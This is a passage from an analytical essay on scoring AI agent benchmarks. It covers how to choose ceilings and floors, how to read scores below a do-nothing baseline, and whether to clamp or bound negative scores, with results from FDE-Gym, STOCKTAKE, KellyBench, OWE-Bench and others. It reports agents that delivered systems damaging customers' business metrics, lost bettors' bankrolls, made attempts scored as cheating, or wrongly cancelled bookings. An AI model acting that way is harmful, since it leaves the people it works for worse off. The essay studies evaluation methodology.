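A third kind of ceiling is the score of a strong reference policy that has only the information available to the agent. Someone forecasting fair coin tosses, for example, can't expect to beat 50%, so the gap between 50% and the theoretical maximum of 100% doesn't measure the forecaster's skill. OWE-Bench's earthquake task has roughly this kind of ceiling, set by a method that locates earthquakes using a model of the ground worked out from the public measurements. In its task of filling cloud gaps in satellite images, the ceiling is the skill of a model trained on the hidden answers. Agents can't see those answers, so a share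 of 50% on the satellite task may be a better performance than 50% on the earthquake task.

The last option is the best result so far. It is easy to find and clearly achievable, but it changes whenever an agent beats it. Suppose the floor is 38%, the best agent scores 60%, and another agent scores 50%. The second agent's share is 12/22, or 55%. When a new agent reaches 80%, the second agent's share drops to 12/42, or 29%, although its score is still 50%. Old and new shares are comparable only if somebody recalculates the old ones.

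Cole and colleagues set the ceiling on four tasks by adding a margin to the best known result, so that matching that result doesn't reach the ceiling. In a task about designing concrete buildings, the ceiling is a cost 0.37% below that of the best known design.

Eight of the remaining ten tasks, including the earthquake and satellite tasks, have ceilings that come from models or reference solutions. The task authors set the targets for the other two.

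The choice of ceiling can affect the share of headroom more than the agent's performance does. One OWE-Bench task is to recognise faults in the bearings of unfamiliar machines. Guessing gets an accuracy of 12.5%, the best known method gets 36%, and the ceiling is 37.5%. With guessing as the floor, the best known method covers 23.5 of 25 points, or 94% of the headroom. If the ceiling were 100%, it would cover 23.5 of 87.5 points, or 27%. The same accuracy can therefore make the problem look nearly solved or mostly unsolved, depending on the ceiling.

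An average over such different ceilings is hard to interpret. The leading model on OWE-Bench, Claude Fable 5.2, averages 54.6%, a little over halfway from the starting point to a ceiling that is a perfect answer on some tasks and a slight improvement on the best known design on others. Cole and colleagues warn that these scores compare the remaining room for improvement only roughly and are not percentages of human ability.

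The benchmark's designers also used the ceilings to select tasks. A candidate task failed the review if a leading model averaged two-thirds of the way from the baseline to the ceiling over three attempts. A higher ceiling therefore made a task more likely to be accepted, and low shares on the benchmark partly result from how the designers chose the tasks.

For a pass/fail benchmark, the best default ceiling is probably 100% after removing tasks known to be impossible, because it is fixed and everyone can check it. For forecasting and other tasks with unavoidable uncertainty, the score of a reference policy that has the same information as the agent is a fairer ceiling, if anyone can build a good one. A report should give the ceiling's value and source next to the floor, so that readers can substitute another ceiling.

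### Scores above one

If an agent scores above the ceiling, its share of headroom is more than 1. This can't happen when the ceiling is the highest possible score, so a share of 1.05 on a test with exact answers means there is a mistake in the grader or the arithmetic.

With any other ceiling, a share above 100% is an ordinary result. Suppose a building costs 100 with the starting method and 80 with the best known design, and the ceiling is set 0.37% below that, at about 79.7. An agent whose design costs 79 has a share of 21/20.3, or about 103%. It has found a cheaper design than the task's creators thought likely, and the ceiling needs updating.

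OWE-Bench's leaderboard would record that design as 100%, because it limits every score to the range from 0 to 100%. The upper limit makes little difference at the moment, because agents seldom reach the ceiling. In the aircraft task, only one of 112 attempts did. As agents improve, the limit would make the best of them look equal, so it is better to publish the uncapped score.

### When the reference is worse than the floor

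A more serious problem with taking the ceiling from a reference agent is that the agent may score below the floor, as any of the learning agents would in Atari Tennis if the floor were the score for doing nothing. The headroom is then negative, and dividing by it reverses the order of the agents.

*Absolute Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested a new training method on 62 Atari games, using random play as the floor and an older method, TRPO, as the reference. If an agent and TRPO both score below random play, the plain formula divides one negative number by another and gives a positive share, which looks like a success. The share also grows as the agent gets worse, so the paper inverts the fraction in this case.

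The table shows what happens in an invented game where random play scores 100 and the reference scores 80:

| Agent's raw score | Plain formula | With the fraction inverted when both are below random |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 99 | 0.05 | 20.00 |
| 101 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 150 | −2.50 | −2.50 |

In the plain column, the worst agent has the highest share and the best agent has the lowest. Inverting the fraction puts the first three agents in the right order, and a value above 1 now correctly means that the agent beat the reference. But an agent that beats random play still gets a negative number, which becomes more negative as its margin grows. Between raw scores of 99 and 101, the result falls from 20 to −0.05.

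A reference score below the do-nothing agent's score can't be the top of a scale that starts at the do-nothing score, however the fraction is rearranged. The scale needs a different ceiling, such as the game's maximum score or a stronger player's score. If there is no better reference, the raw scores of the agent, the reference and the do-nothing agent are more informative than any ratio of them.

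## What a score below the floor shows

Suppose a company's refund system saves it $100,000 a month, and an expert's improved version saves $150,000. The old system is the floor and the expert's version is the ceiling. An agent whose version saves $80,000 has a share of headroom of −40%, and an agent whose version saves $50,000 has −100%.

A negative share means the outcome was worse on this metric than if the agent had not acted. A share of −1 means the agent lost as much as the ceiling solution would have gained, so the share depends on the ceiling as well as on the loss. If the expert's version saved only $110,000, the agent whose version saves $80,000 would have a share of −2, although it cost the company the same $20,000.

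A score below zero shows that an agent did worse than the baseline on that metric, not necessarily that it was harmful. Some agents score below zero because they broke something. Others do so because the benchmark deducts points for asking questions, or because its zero is set at the score of a fairly good competitor.

### Systems that leave the customer worse off

*FDE-Gym* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives agents the job of a forward-deployed engineer, whom a software vendor sends to work inside a customer's organisation. The benchmark has 95 tasks from 20 scenarios in 18 sectors, which industry experts adapted from real projects. The agent gets a copy of the customer's production system, some documents and data, and a staff directory. It can message simulated employees, whose knowledge and patience follow a script. When the agent finishes, the benchmark installs whatever it built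 and measures the customer's own business metric on data the agent hasn't seen.

A customer may not ask for what it needs. In one scenario, a vice president at a drilling operator wants a daily summary email and a chat box for questions about the wells, but the money is in the credit the operator claims each month for downtime that was its contractor's fault. An old script selects which hours to claim. It gets at least one line wrong every month, and the resulting dispute holds up the whole credit. An agent can deliver the email and the chat box on time without improving the metric at all.

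The floor is the customer's unchanged system, and the ceiling is an expert's solution. The share of headroom on this scale is called the uplift, *U*. The benchmark then subtracts a charge, *C*, for taking up the customer's time:

*S* = *U* − *C*

Each employee has a penalty per message, which rises if the agent exhausts their patience or breaks a rule about whom to contact. In some scenarios, trial runs and days spent waiting add to the penalty. Nobody tells the agent about any of this. An incident, such as an unauthorised action, cancels any gain but not a loss.

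A task enters the benchmark only if it passes four tests:

- The expert's solution scores at least 0.95.
- The unchanged system scores 0.
- A solution that does exactly what the customer asked, and looks no further, scores at most 0.2. If the request was correct and complete, this solution must score at least 0.95 instead.
- Shortcuts, such as passing every uncertain decision to a human, score at most 0.8.

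These tests give 0 and 1 a clear meaning, and an idle agent gets no credit, whereas on τ-bench it does. But none of them includes a solution that should score below zero. How far below zero a bad system scores depends on the customer's metric and the size of the expert's gain, and the tests don't check this separately.

Yang and colleagues ran 13 model configurations from seven providers, three times on each task, starting from the customer's original request. The uplift in this table is the average before the contact charge:

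| Model | Score | Uplift | Contact charge | Tasks below zero, of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 18 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 17 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 28 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 28 |
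| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 39 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 44 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 63 |
| Mistral Small 4 | −0.32 | −0.31 | 0.01 | 57 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.33 | −0.23 | 0.09 | 79 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (thinking) | −0.35 | −0.27 | 0.08 | 74 |

Even the best model gets little more than halfway to the expert's result, and it scores below zero on 5 tasks. GPT-5.5 has a slightly positive average but scores below zero on 44 tasks, nearly half the total.

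### Damage or charges?

GPT-6 Luna and Mistral Small 4 both average below zero, for different reasons. Luna's uplift is 0.00 and its charge is 0.12, so the charge accounts for its whole score of −0.12. On average, its systems left the customers' metrics unchanged, although it may have helped some customers and hurt others by similar amounts. Mistral's charge is only 0.01, so almost all of its −0.32 comes from the systems it delivered, which made the customers' metrics worse.

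Mistral's charge is low because it asked employees only 0.7 questions per task. It obtained 6% of the key facts they could have given it. The three leading models asked 10 to 12 questions per task and obtained 72% to 85%.

Missing information explains much, but not all, of the damage. The benchmark also includes a version of the 20 original tasks whose instructions state the real problem and all the rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.11 with these instructions and −0.25 with the customer's request. Mistral improved from −0.31 to −0.07, which is still slightly worse than leaving the system alone.

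Removing the charge also reduces the number of tasks below zero. The count falls from 57 to 51 for Mistral and from 74 to 55 for Haiku with extended thinking. Each of the three leading models has only 1 to 4 such tasks left. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, has 18 with the charge included, so at least 14 of those are below zero only because of the charge.

Yang and colleagues conclude that delivering nothing would have been better on the tasks that scored below zero. For Mistral's 51 tasks, this follows from the customer's metric alone. For Astra's 14, it also depends on whether the benchmark's prices for employees' time are right. The experts who wrote the scenarios chose those prices, and Yang and colleagues describe them as a model of the cost, not a measurement. If a customer valued its employees' time at half the benchmark's price, some of those 14 scores might become positive.

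The number of tasks below zero doesn't show how large the losses were. Haiku without extended thinking scored below zero on 79 tasks and Mistral on only 57, but their averages are nearly equal. On 23 tasks, Mistral's system lost more than the expert's solution would have gained, which puts its uplift below −1. The average counts anything worse than −1 as −1, so it understates these losses.

Outsiders can't yet check most of this. The 75 variants of the original tasks and all the expert solutions are secret, to keep them out of training data. The lead author's company, DeepLethe, also runs the benchmark's online platform and leaderboard, though no author is affiliated with a developer of the models tested.

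### Worse than a simple rule

A negative score means something different when the floor is a policy that does the job. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) puts an agent in charge of ordering stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Six things can go wrong that the agent can't see directly, including a failing supplier, a congested port and a closed canal. Each week the agent reads noisy signs of these problems, places an order and writes down its reasons.

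Sea freight costs about $4 a unit and takes three weeks or more. Air freight costs $15 and arrives the following week. Each sale missed for lack of stock costs the importer $20, and each unit in storage or in transit costs $1 a week. An agent that spots trouble early can therefore prepare for it cheaply, but it can also spend more on preparation than the trouble would have cost.

The floor is a standard stock rule that ignores signs of hidden problems. Each week it orders enough to bring the total in storage and in transit up to a fixed level, about 93 units with the paper's settings. The ceiling is a program that reads the same weekly reports as the agent. It calculates how likely each problem is, simulates about 200 possible futures and picks the cheapest action from a short list. It is given the true probabilities behind the simulation, while the agent gets only a description in words.

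The hidden events don't depend on what anyone orders, so the stock rule and the reference program can face the same events as the agent. In one simulation, the stock rule cost $9,101, the reference program averaged $6,932, and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539. Claude therefore saved $562 of the $2,169 headroom between the two policies, which gives it a skill score of 0.26.

Each of four models ran once on each of 50 simulations. The skill scores leave out one simulation in which the reference program cost more than the stock rule.

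| Model | Mean skill | Median skill | Below the stock rule, of 49 | Hidden problems noticed | Ran out of stock in weeks with a correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 8 | 88% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 9 | 88% | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 28 | 87% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −0.23 | 0.15 | 22 | 84% | 26% |

All four models noticed most of the problems, usually in the week the problems began. Grok and DeepSeek noticed them slightly sooner than the other two but still had negative average scores. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models differ in how they act on a diagnosis, and that Grok and DeepSeek paid too much for protection.

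One of DeepSeek's runs fits this explanation well. The canal closed for two weeks, and DeepSeek correctly identified the closure. It then fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew in extra units and ordered 80 more by sea, although it already had 117 in transit and was selling about 20 a week. The canal soon reopened, but the importer still had to pay for the extra stock. The run cost $7,950, which gave it a skill score of −1.45.

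There is less evidence that this happened generally. Deb and Krishnan read the written reasons from runs by Grok and DeepSeek but didn't break down the two models' costs. They also note that these models ran out of stock least often after a correct diagnosis, but DeepSeek's 26% is the same as GPT-5.4's to the nearest point. The best cost evidence for overpaying comes from Claude Sonnet 5, which did well overall. In each of the nine simulations where it lost to the stock rule, it spent more on air freight than the amount it lost by.

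An agent with a negative skill score may still save the importer money compared with ordering nothing. The agent is allowed to order nothing, but Deb and Krishnan report no run in which it did. We can use the published prices to roughly estimate what that would cost in the simulation with the canal closure, where demand stayed at its normal 20 units a week. The importer starts with 80 units, so without any orders it would sell out after four weeks. It would then miss about 20 sales a week for 22 weeks, at a cost of about $8,800, plus roughly $100 for storage. DeepSeek's run, which scored −1.45, cost $7,950, or about $950 less, so it was probably still better than ordering nothing.

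### Losing money that was safe

Betting has a much clearer do-nothing outcome, because someone who doesn't bet keeps their money. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gave models a bankroll and the bookmakers' odds for every match of the 2023–24 English Premier League season. The models could study decades of past results, write prediction software and update it after each day's matches. Grady and colleagues work at General Reasoning, the company that built the benchmark.

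The rules require at least one bet on each of 120 matchdays, so an agent can't abstain completely, but it can bet just a penny each time. If it lost all 120 bets, it would lose £1.20 of its £220 starting bankroll, or about 0.5%. The floor is therefore very close to zero return.

All five models lost money on average over five runs:

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
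| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

Only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit, and 6 lost everything. In one run, GPT-5.4 concluded that it couldn't beat the bookmakers, so it bet a penny on 60% of the matchdays.

A bankroll can keep growing, so this benchmark has no natural ceiling. A human with two years' experience with football models returned 5.1% over the season. GPT-5.4's share of headroom is about −1.5 with that return as the ceiling, and −0.23 with its own best run as the ceiling. The choice of ceiling changes the size of the result but not its sign, so the percentage lost is a better figure to report.

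A score below the floor doesn't prove that the bets were bad, because even a bettor with a real advantage can lose money over a season. The human made 39 bets, and by the human's own model, they had a 38% chance of losing money overall.

Grady and colleagues' best check on bad luck is to compare the models' probabilities with those implied by the odds. They use log loss, which penalises a forecaster for giving a low probability to what then happens. This measure is closely related to profit. Suppose a bettor divides the whole bankroll among the possible results in proportion to their estimated probabilities *p*, at odds that imply probabilities *q* and include no margin for the bookmaker. If the true probabilities are *p*\*, the expected growth of the logarithm of the bankroll is

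Σ *p*\* log(*p*/*q*) = (expected log loss of the odds) − (expected log loss of the bettor)

The bankroll therefore tends to grow only if the bettor's forecasts are more accurate than the odds. On the bets they placed, all five models' forecasts were less accurate. The gap was 0.016 for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.080 for Kimi. The bookmaker's margin of about 5.3% made it even harder to profit.

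This is good evidence that the losses were more than bad luck, but all the runs used the same season. That season was unusual, with 3.28 goals per match (the historical average is 2.67) and 82 draws (the usual number is 97). A model that relied on past seasons would have overestimated the number of draws in every run. Fixing this would require runs on other seasons, rather than more runs on the same one.

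Some of the losses had little to do with forecasting. Kimi wrote a correct formula for limiting its stakes but never managed to use it. A badly formatted command then put 98% of its remaining money on a match between Burnley and Luton.

### The poker player who always folds

Comparisons with an agent that barely plays are older than language models. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) compared strong poker programs with a player who folds every hand. In the two-player game it studied, one player must bet one big blind before each hand and the other must bet half of one, and they swap amounts after every hand. A player who always folds therefore loses an average of 0.75 big blinds per hand against any opponent.

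Lisý and Bowling wrote an opponent that is given the exact probability of a poker program making each move with each hand. They used it to test four programs, including the second- and third-placed entries in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. It won more than 3.18 big blinds per hand against each, over four times what it would have won from a player who always folds. A perfect opponent would win at least as much against these programs.

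These programs were far better than folding in ordinary play. The third-placed program, Act1, lost an average of 0.017 big blinds per hand to the two programs above it. Its share of headroom in the competition, with always folding as the floor and breaking even as the ceiling, was (0.75 − 0.017)/0.75, or 98%. Against the opponent that Lisý and Bowling wrote, its share was below −300%.

Both numbers are correct. Act1 would have been a poor choice against someone who had a copy of it, and a good one against the other competitors. A report of a below-floor score should therefore describe the conditions under which the agent got it, especially if someone chose those conditions to find the agent's weaknesses.

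### From a negative score to harm

On the counterfactual account of harm, a common one in philosophy, an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. Measuring a score from a do-nothing floor makes the same comparison.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) mathematically defines detrimental performance as performance below a baseline. The baseline is the expected value of not deploying the agent, according to the preferences of the person deciding whether to deploy it.

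Their baseline includes what people would do without the agent. FDE-Gym's floor doesn't, because it keeps the customer's old system unchanged. An agent can therefore score zero on FDE-Gym and still do worse than the customer's own staff would have done.

The definition also uses an expected value rather than a single result. A sensible decision that turns out badly can therefore harm someone on the counterfactual account without being detrimental performance in Marklund and colleagues' sense. People need the expected value when choosing an agent, though someone who has already lost money will care about the result.

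A negative score is evidence of harm only after some other explanations have been checked.

A score below the floor may be **noise**, and might be positive on a rerun. Yang and colleagues give 95% intervals for their averages, and the whole interval is below zero for all four configurations with a negative average. Luna's interval is the closest to zero, at −0.20 to −0.05. The result for any one task is less certain because it rests on three runs. STOCKTAKE has one run per simulation and no interval for its skill scores. Grok lost to the stock rule in 28 of 49 simulations, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about two times in five. DeepSeek beat the rule in most simulations, but its average is negative because its losses were larger than its gains. Repeating the runs and reporting an interval would test for noise.

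The benchmark may have deducted a cost that the user wouldn't incur. Evaluators can check this by also publishing the score before the deduction, as FDE-Gym does, and then asking what the deducted cost would be in practice.

If a benchmark sets zero at the score of a working rule or another agent, someone needs to run an agent that does nothing to find the do-nothing baseline. The Atari scores showed that a random agent is no substitute.

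**The metric may leave out an outcome that matters.** The vice president at the drilling operator wanted an AI success story for a board meeting. An agent that delivers the email and the chat box may provide one and still score slightly below zero if it sent a few messages along the way. The omission can also hide harm. A system could improve the customer's metric by treating the customer's suppliers unfairly, and its score would be positive unless the metric or the incident rules covered this. Evaluators can check for such omissions by listing the people the system affects and measuring at least one outcome that matters to each group.

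A good decision can still score below the floor if it happens to turn out badly. To check for this, a benchmark can judge the decision by what the agent could have known, or repeat it under many different conditions. KellyBench's log loss is a check of the first kind, though it covers only one season. STOCKTAKE partly does both, because its reference program gets the same reports as the agent and the test covers many simulations.

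FDE-Gym installs whatever exists when an agent runs out of time, turns or money. Qwen 3.8 Flash submitted its work within the limits on only 11 of its 152 combinations of task and instructions, so many of its scores describe unfinished systems. A negative score shows what would happen if a customer relied on the system without testing it first, which a real customer probably wouldn't do. Scoring submitted systems separately, or letting a reviewer reject a delivery, would give a better estimate of the damage in practice.

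KellyBench gives the best evidence of harm here, because its floor is almost inert, the bankroll is exactly what the owner cares about, and the models' forecasts were worse than the odds. Mistral's results on FDE-Gym are also strong evidence, because its systems damaged the customers' metrics before any charge and its average is well below zero. That evidence would be stronger if Yang and colleagues reported how many of the damaging systems Mistral had submitted as finished. Luna's −0.12 mainly shows that it took up employees' time without improving anything. The STOCKTAKE scores don't show that any model was worse than using no model.

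The counterfactual account has a well-known problem that no benchmark can remove. Suppose an agent wrongly cancels a customer's booking an hour before the airline would have cancelled the flight. The customer ends up no worse off, so on this account the agent did no harm, and a metric based on final outcomes would record none. Most people would still want to know that the agent cancels bookings by mistake, because the next flight may not be cancelled. Checking the agent's actions is therefore useful even when its score is at or above the floor.

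### How bad is −1?

A share of −1 may be only a small loss. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a robot that knocks over a vase, which is worse than not using the robot but hardly a catastrophe.

To measure the size of a loss, Marklund and colleagues add a second reference point below the baseline, the orthogonal value. It is the value of a world that has developed without any connection to what people want. In the building game Minecraft, where a player may have spent months on a city, it could be the value of a world filled with random blocks. A malicious agent could produce something worse, such as a city designed to frighten its owner, but the researchers are more concerned with agents that destroy what people value while pursuing something else.

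Let *V* be the agent's expected value, *V*₀ the baseline value and *V*⊥ the orthogonal value. Provided that *V*₀ is greater than *V*⊥, the degree of catastrophe is

(*V*₀ − *V*) / (*V*₀ − *V*⊥)

This measure is 0 if the agent matches the baseline, and 1 if it destroys everything that made the baseline better than an arbitrary world. The share of headroom is the same loss divided by what the best solution could have gained, so the two measures can differ widely.

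In a small grid world from Marklund and colleagues, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. Suppose the ceiling is 9, which leaves 1.2 points of headroom. An agent with an expected value of 6.6 is 1.2 points below the baseline, so its share of headroom is −1. Its degree of catastrophe is 1.2/7.8, or about 15%. If the ceiling were 7.9, the same agent's share of headroom would be −12, but its degree of catastrophe would still be about 15%.

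The orthogonal value is hard to calculate for a real organisation, and none of the benchmarks above includes it. It is simpler to report a loss in the metric's own units, next to the value of what the customer already had. If a company's old system saved $100,000 a month and Mistral's system loses $20,000 of that, the company has lost a fifth of its savings, regardless of how much an expert could have added.

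## Setting negative scores to zero, and the alternatives

When an agent scores below the do-nothing baseline, the evaluator has to decide how much the loss counts in the average, and this choice can change which agent ranks first. Some benchmarks count the loss as zero, some limit it to −1, and some count it in full. A fourth method divides losses and gains by different numbers.

### Clamping at zero

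Clamping replaces every negative share of headroom, *h*, with zero:

*h*<sub>clamped</sub> = max(*h*, 0)

The 2014 planning competition scored programs this way, according to Nyberg and Johnson, who cite Vallati, Chrpa and colleagues, in *The 2014 International Planning Competition*. The score on each problem is

max(*R* − *R*<sub>low</sub>, 0) / (*R*<sub>max</sub> − *R*<sub>low</sub>)

Here *R* is the program's average return, *R*<sub>low</sub> is the higher of the average returns from playing randomly and from doing nothing, and *R*<sub>max</sub> is the highest average return of any method in the comparison.

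The 2011 competition run by ICAPS, a planning conference, let a program skip any problem and receive the better of the random and do-nothing averages. If negative scores are set to zero, a program that tries a problem and does badly gets the same score as one that skips it, so there is no reason not to try, which may be why organisers would ignore losses.

However, setting negative scores to zero hides whether an agent matched the baseline or did worse. On the lift-control problems, Nyberg and Johnson's agents trained by reinforcement learning averaged 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.00. They did no better than the trivial policies, but the score would be the same whether they left the lifts standing still or kept sending them to the wrong floors.

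OWE-Bench clamps at both ends. With *r* for the reward, *b* for the starting solution's reward and *c* for the ceiling, the score is

max(0, min(1, (*r* − *b*)/(*c* − *b*)))

An agent scores zero if it returns the starting solution unchanged or makes it worse. Cole and colleagues also give zero to attempts that involved cheating. An invalid submission presumably scores zero too, since it gets the lowest reward the task allows.

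They do publish the number of tasks on which none of a model's eight attempts beat the starting solution. That number is 6 of 26 for Inkling, 3 each for Grok 4.7 and Beam 1.0, and 0 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. Inkling used only 8% of its time limit on average, so it may often have changed very little. The clamped scores can't confirm this, because they would be the same if Inkling had made the solutions worse.

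### How clamping can reverse a ranking

Suppose agent A scores +0.6 on five tasks and −0.6 on five others, while agent B scores +0.25 on all ten. A averages 0 and B averages 0.25. Clamping A's negative scores to zero raises its average to 0.30, which puts it ahead of B.

Setting negative scores to zero raises an agent's average by exactly the amount those scores had lowered it, so the agent that did the most damage gets the biggest increase.

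KellyBench, the betting test, doesn't clamp its results, but they show how large the effect can be. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had one profitable run. If every losing run counted as zero, the averages would be:

| Model | Average return | Average with losing runs set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +6.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +4.3% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | 0% |
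| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +6.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | 0% |

Gemini lost two-thirds of its money on average. With clamping, it looks like a profitable bettor, almost level with GPT-5.4 and ahead of Claude.

### How clamping turns noise into a gain

Clamping also favours agents whose results vary a lot. Suppose an agent has no real effect, so its true share of headroom is zero, but its measured share varies around zero with a normal distribution of standard deviation σ. Without clamping, the positive and negative errors cancel over many tasks. With clamping, only the positive errors remain, and the expected score is

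∫₀<sup>∞</sup> *x* · e<sup>−*x*²/(2σ²)</sup>/(σ√(2π)) d*x* = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

If σ is 0.25, this useless agent averages about 0.10. Adding more tasks doesn't reduce the average, because each one has the same bias.

Setting negative scores to zero can give a harmful agent a positive expected score. If an agent's measured score is normally distributed around its true share μ with standard deviation σ, its expected clamped score is μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal. If μ is −0.1 and σ is 0.3, the expected clamped score is about +0.08.

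The bias shrinks if the evaluator averages several runs of a task before clamping, because the average of *n* independent runs has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*. Averaging three runs would cut the bias from 0.4σ to 0.23σ, and averaging 30, the most the 2011 planning competition counted per problem, would cut it to 0.07σ.

Andrey, a competitor, warned the organisers of one of these planning competitions in a message titled *I have 2 questions* that inaction or random play might be the best policy on some problems, or so close to the best that chance would hide the difference. The 2014 formula would handle such a problem badly because, if no program can really beat inaction, *R*<sub>max</sub> is above *R*<sub>low</sub> only by luck. The luckiest program then gets a perfect score of 1, and programs that fell below the floor get 0, whether they were unlucky or bad.

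The same choice arises in language-model tests when a score falls below chance level. BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks from 2022, let such scores be negative. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, in its 2024 version, set them to zero. The noise bias remains in multiple-choice tests, even though a wrong answer damages nothing. On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser's score has a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points, or 5.8% of the range from chance to a perfect score. Over many such tests, the guesser would average about 2.3% of that range if negative scores were set to zero, and 0% if they were kept.

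Setting negative scores to zero also hides scores far below chance, which are worth investigating because they may come from a wrong answer key or a model that is consistently misled.

### Bounding at −1

Bounding keeps the minus sign but limits how much a single loss can count:

*h*<sub>bounded</sub> = max(*h*, −1)

*AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that also limits gains to +1. It tests whether agents can tune hyperparameters, the settings of a machine-learning experiment, such as the learning rate. Its 30 tasks come from published research code. In each task, the agent sees the results and logs of a run with standard settings, then gets five attempts to improve the results. Only the last attempt counts, even if an earlier one was better.

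The floor is the result with the standard settings, so an agent that did not change them would score about zero. The ceiling is the result the original paper or repository reported.

Huai and colleagues bound the scores because the baseline and the published result are close together on some tasks. If the standard settings reach 90% accuracy and the published result is 91%, an agent that ends at 80% scores −10. Without a bound, that one task would cancel ten perfect scores.

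Three agents, GLM-5.1, Kimi-2.6 and GLM-4.7, averaged −1.000 on the two graph-learning tasks, so they hit the limit on both. Their overall averages were still positive. We can roughly estimate what clamping would have done by setting each agent's negative category averages to zero:

| Agent or method | Published average | With negative categories set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.175 | 0.21 |
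| Qwen3-32B | 0.148 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4-14B | 0.130 | 0.19 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.112 | 0.23 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 0.110 | 0.22 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.080 | 0.21 |
| Random search | −0.034 | 0.09 |

The three agents that failed both graph tasks would catch up with or overtake the three above them. Random search, which tries settings without looking at the logs, would look useful instead of slightly harmful. Clamping each task separately would leave these averages the same or raise them further, so the exact order might differ.

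FDE-Gym bounds losses but not gains, and only when it calculates an average. Each run contributes

max(*U*<sub>adj</sub>, −1) − *C*

Here *C* is the contact charge, and *U*<sub>adj</sub> is the uplift after the incident rule, which replaces *U* with min(*U*, 0) if there was an incident and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Yang and colleagues added the bound so that extreme business losses wouldn't dominate the average.

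Suppose a delivered system has an uplift of −3 and a contact charge of 0.1. The run's own score is −3.1, but it counts as −1.1 in the average because the uplift is raised to the bound of −1 before the charge is subtracted. This order ensures that the full charge for the time an agent takes up always counts.

The incident rule does the opposite of clamping by setting positive scores to zero. After an incident, a system with an uplift of +0.7 drops to zero, while one with an uplift of −0.4 stays at −0.4. An incident therefore doesn't lower the score of an agent that has already made things worse. The bound has a similar weakness, because once a loss reaches −1, making it ten times larger doesn't change the average.

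Bounding causes much less noise bias than clamping. With limits of −1 and +1, an agent with no effect still averages zero, because the limits remove equal amounts from each side. A lower limit alone causes a small upward bias of about 0.004 for a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 0.20 for clamping at zero.

### Leaving scores unbounded

The simplest choice is to average the shares as they are. IDA-Bench's main result is the percentage of tasks on which an agent matches a human's data-analysis notebook, but Li and colleagues also report an unbounded score. For error measures, it is

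(notebook's error − agent's error) / (notebook's error − lowest possible error)

For accuracy measures, the denominator is the highest possible result minus the notebook's result. The printed formula has "lower bound" in place of the highest possible result, which must be a mistake. Zero is the score for matching the human's notebook, not for doing nothing, so a negative score means only that the agent did worse than the notebook.

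All six agents averaged below zero:

| Agent | Valid submissions | Average score of valid submissions | Runs scoring above −0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini | 96% | −0.025 | 68% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 88% | −0.045 | 64% |
| OpenAI o3 | 12% | −0.082 | 4% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 100% | −0.207 | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | −0.296 | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | −1.315 | 32% |

DeepSeek-R1's results show how much a few bad scores can lower an average. Of its 17 valid submissions, 8 scored above −0.05, so the other 9 must have averaged below −2.4. If the minimum score had been −1, its overall average would have been no worse than about −0.55.

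Averaging scores without a lower limit preserves the size of each loss, which is useful if that size means something. Here the size depends heavily on the notebook's accuracy. If the notebook is 60% accurate and the agent 56%, the agent's score is −0.1. If the notebook is 98% accurate and the agent 94%, the score is −2, although the agent is again four points behind. When the notebook is perfect, the score's denominator is zero, and Li and colleagues suggest giving an imperfect agent a fixed score such as −1.

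The average for o3, the third-placed agent, covers only 3 of its 25 runs because the other 22 produced no valid submission. Leaving failed runs out of an average can inflate an agent's score as much as setting negative scores to zero.

### Dividing losses by a different range

Gains have a natural limit at the ceiling. If the raw score also has a lowest possible value, *M*, losses can have a limit of their own:

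- (*S* − *F*) / (*C* − *F*) if the score *S* is at or above the floor *F*
- (*S* − *F*) / (*F* − *M*) if it is below

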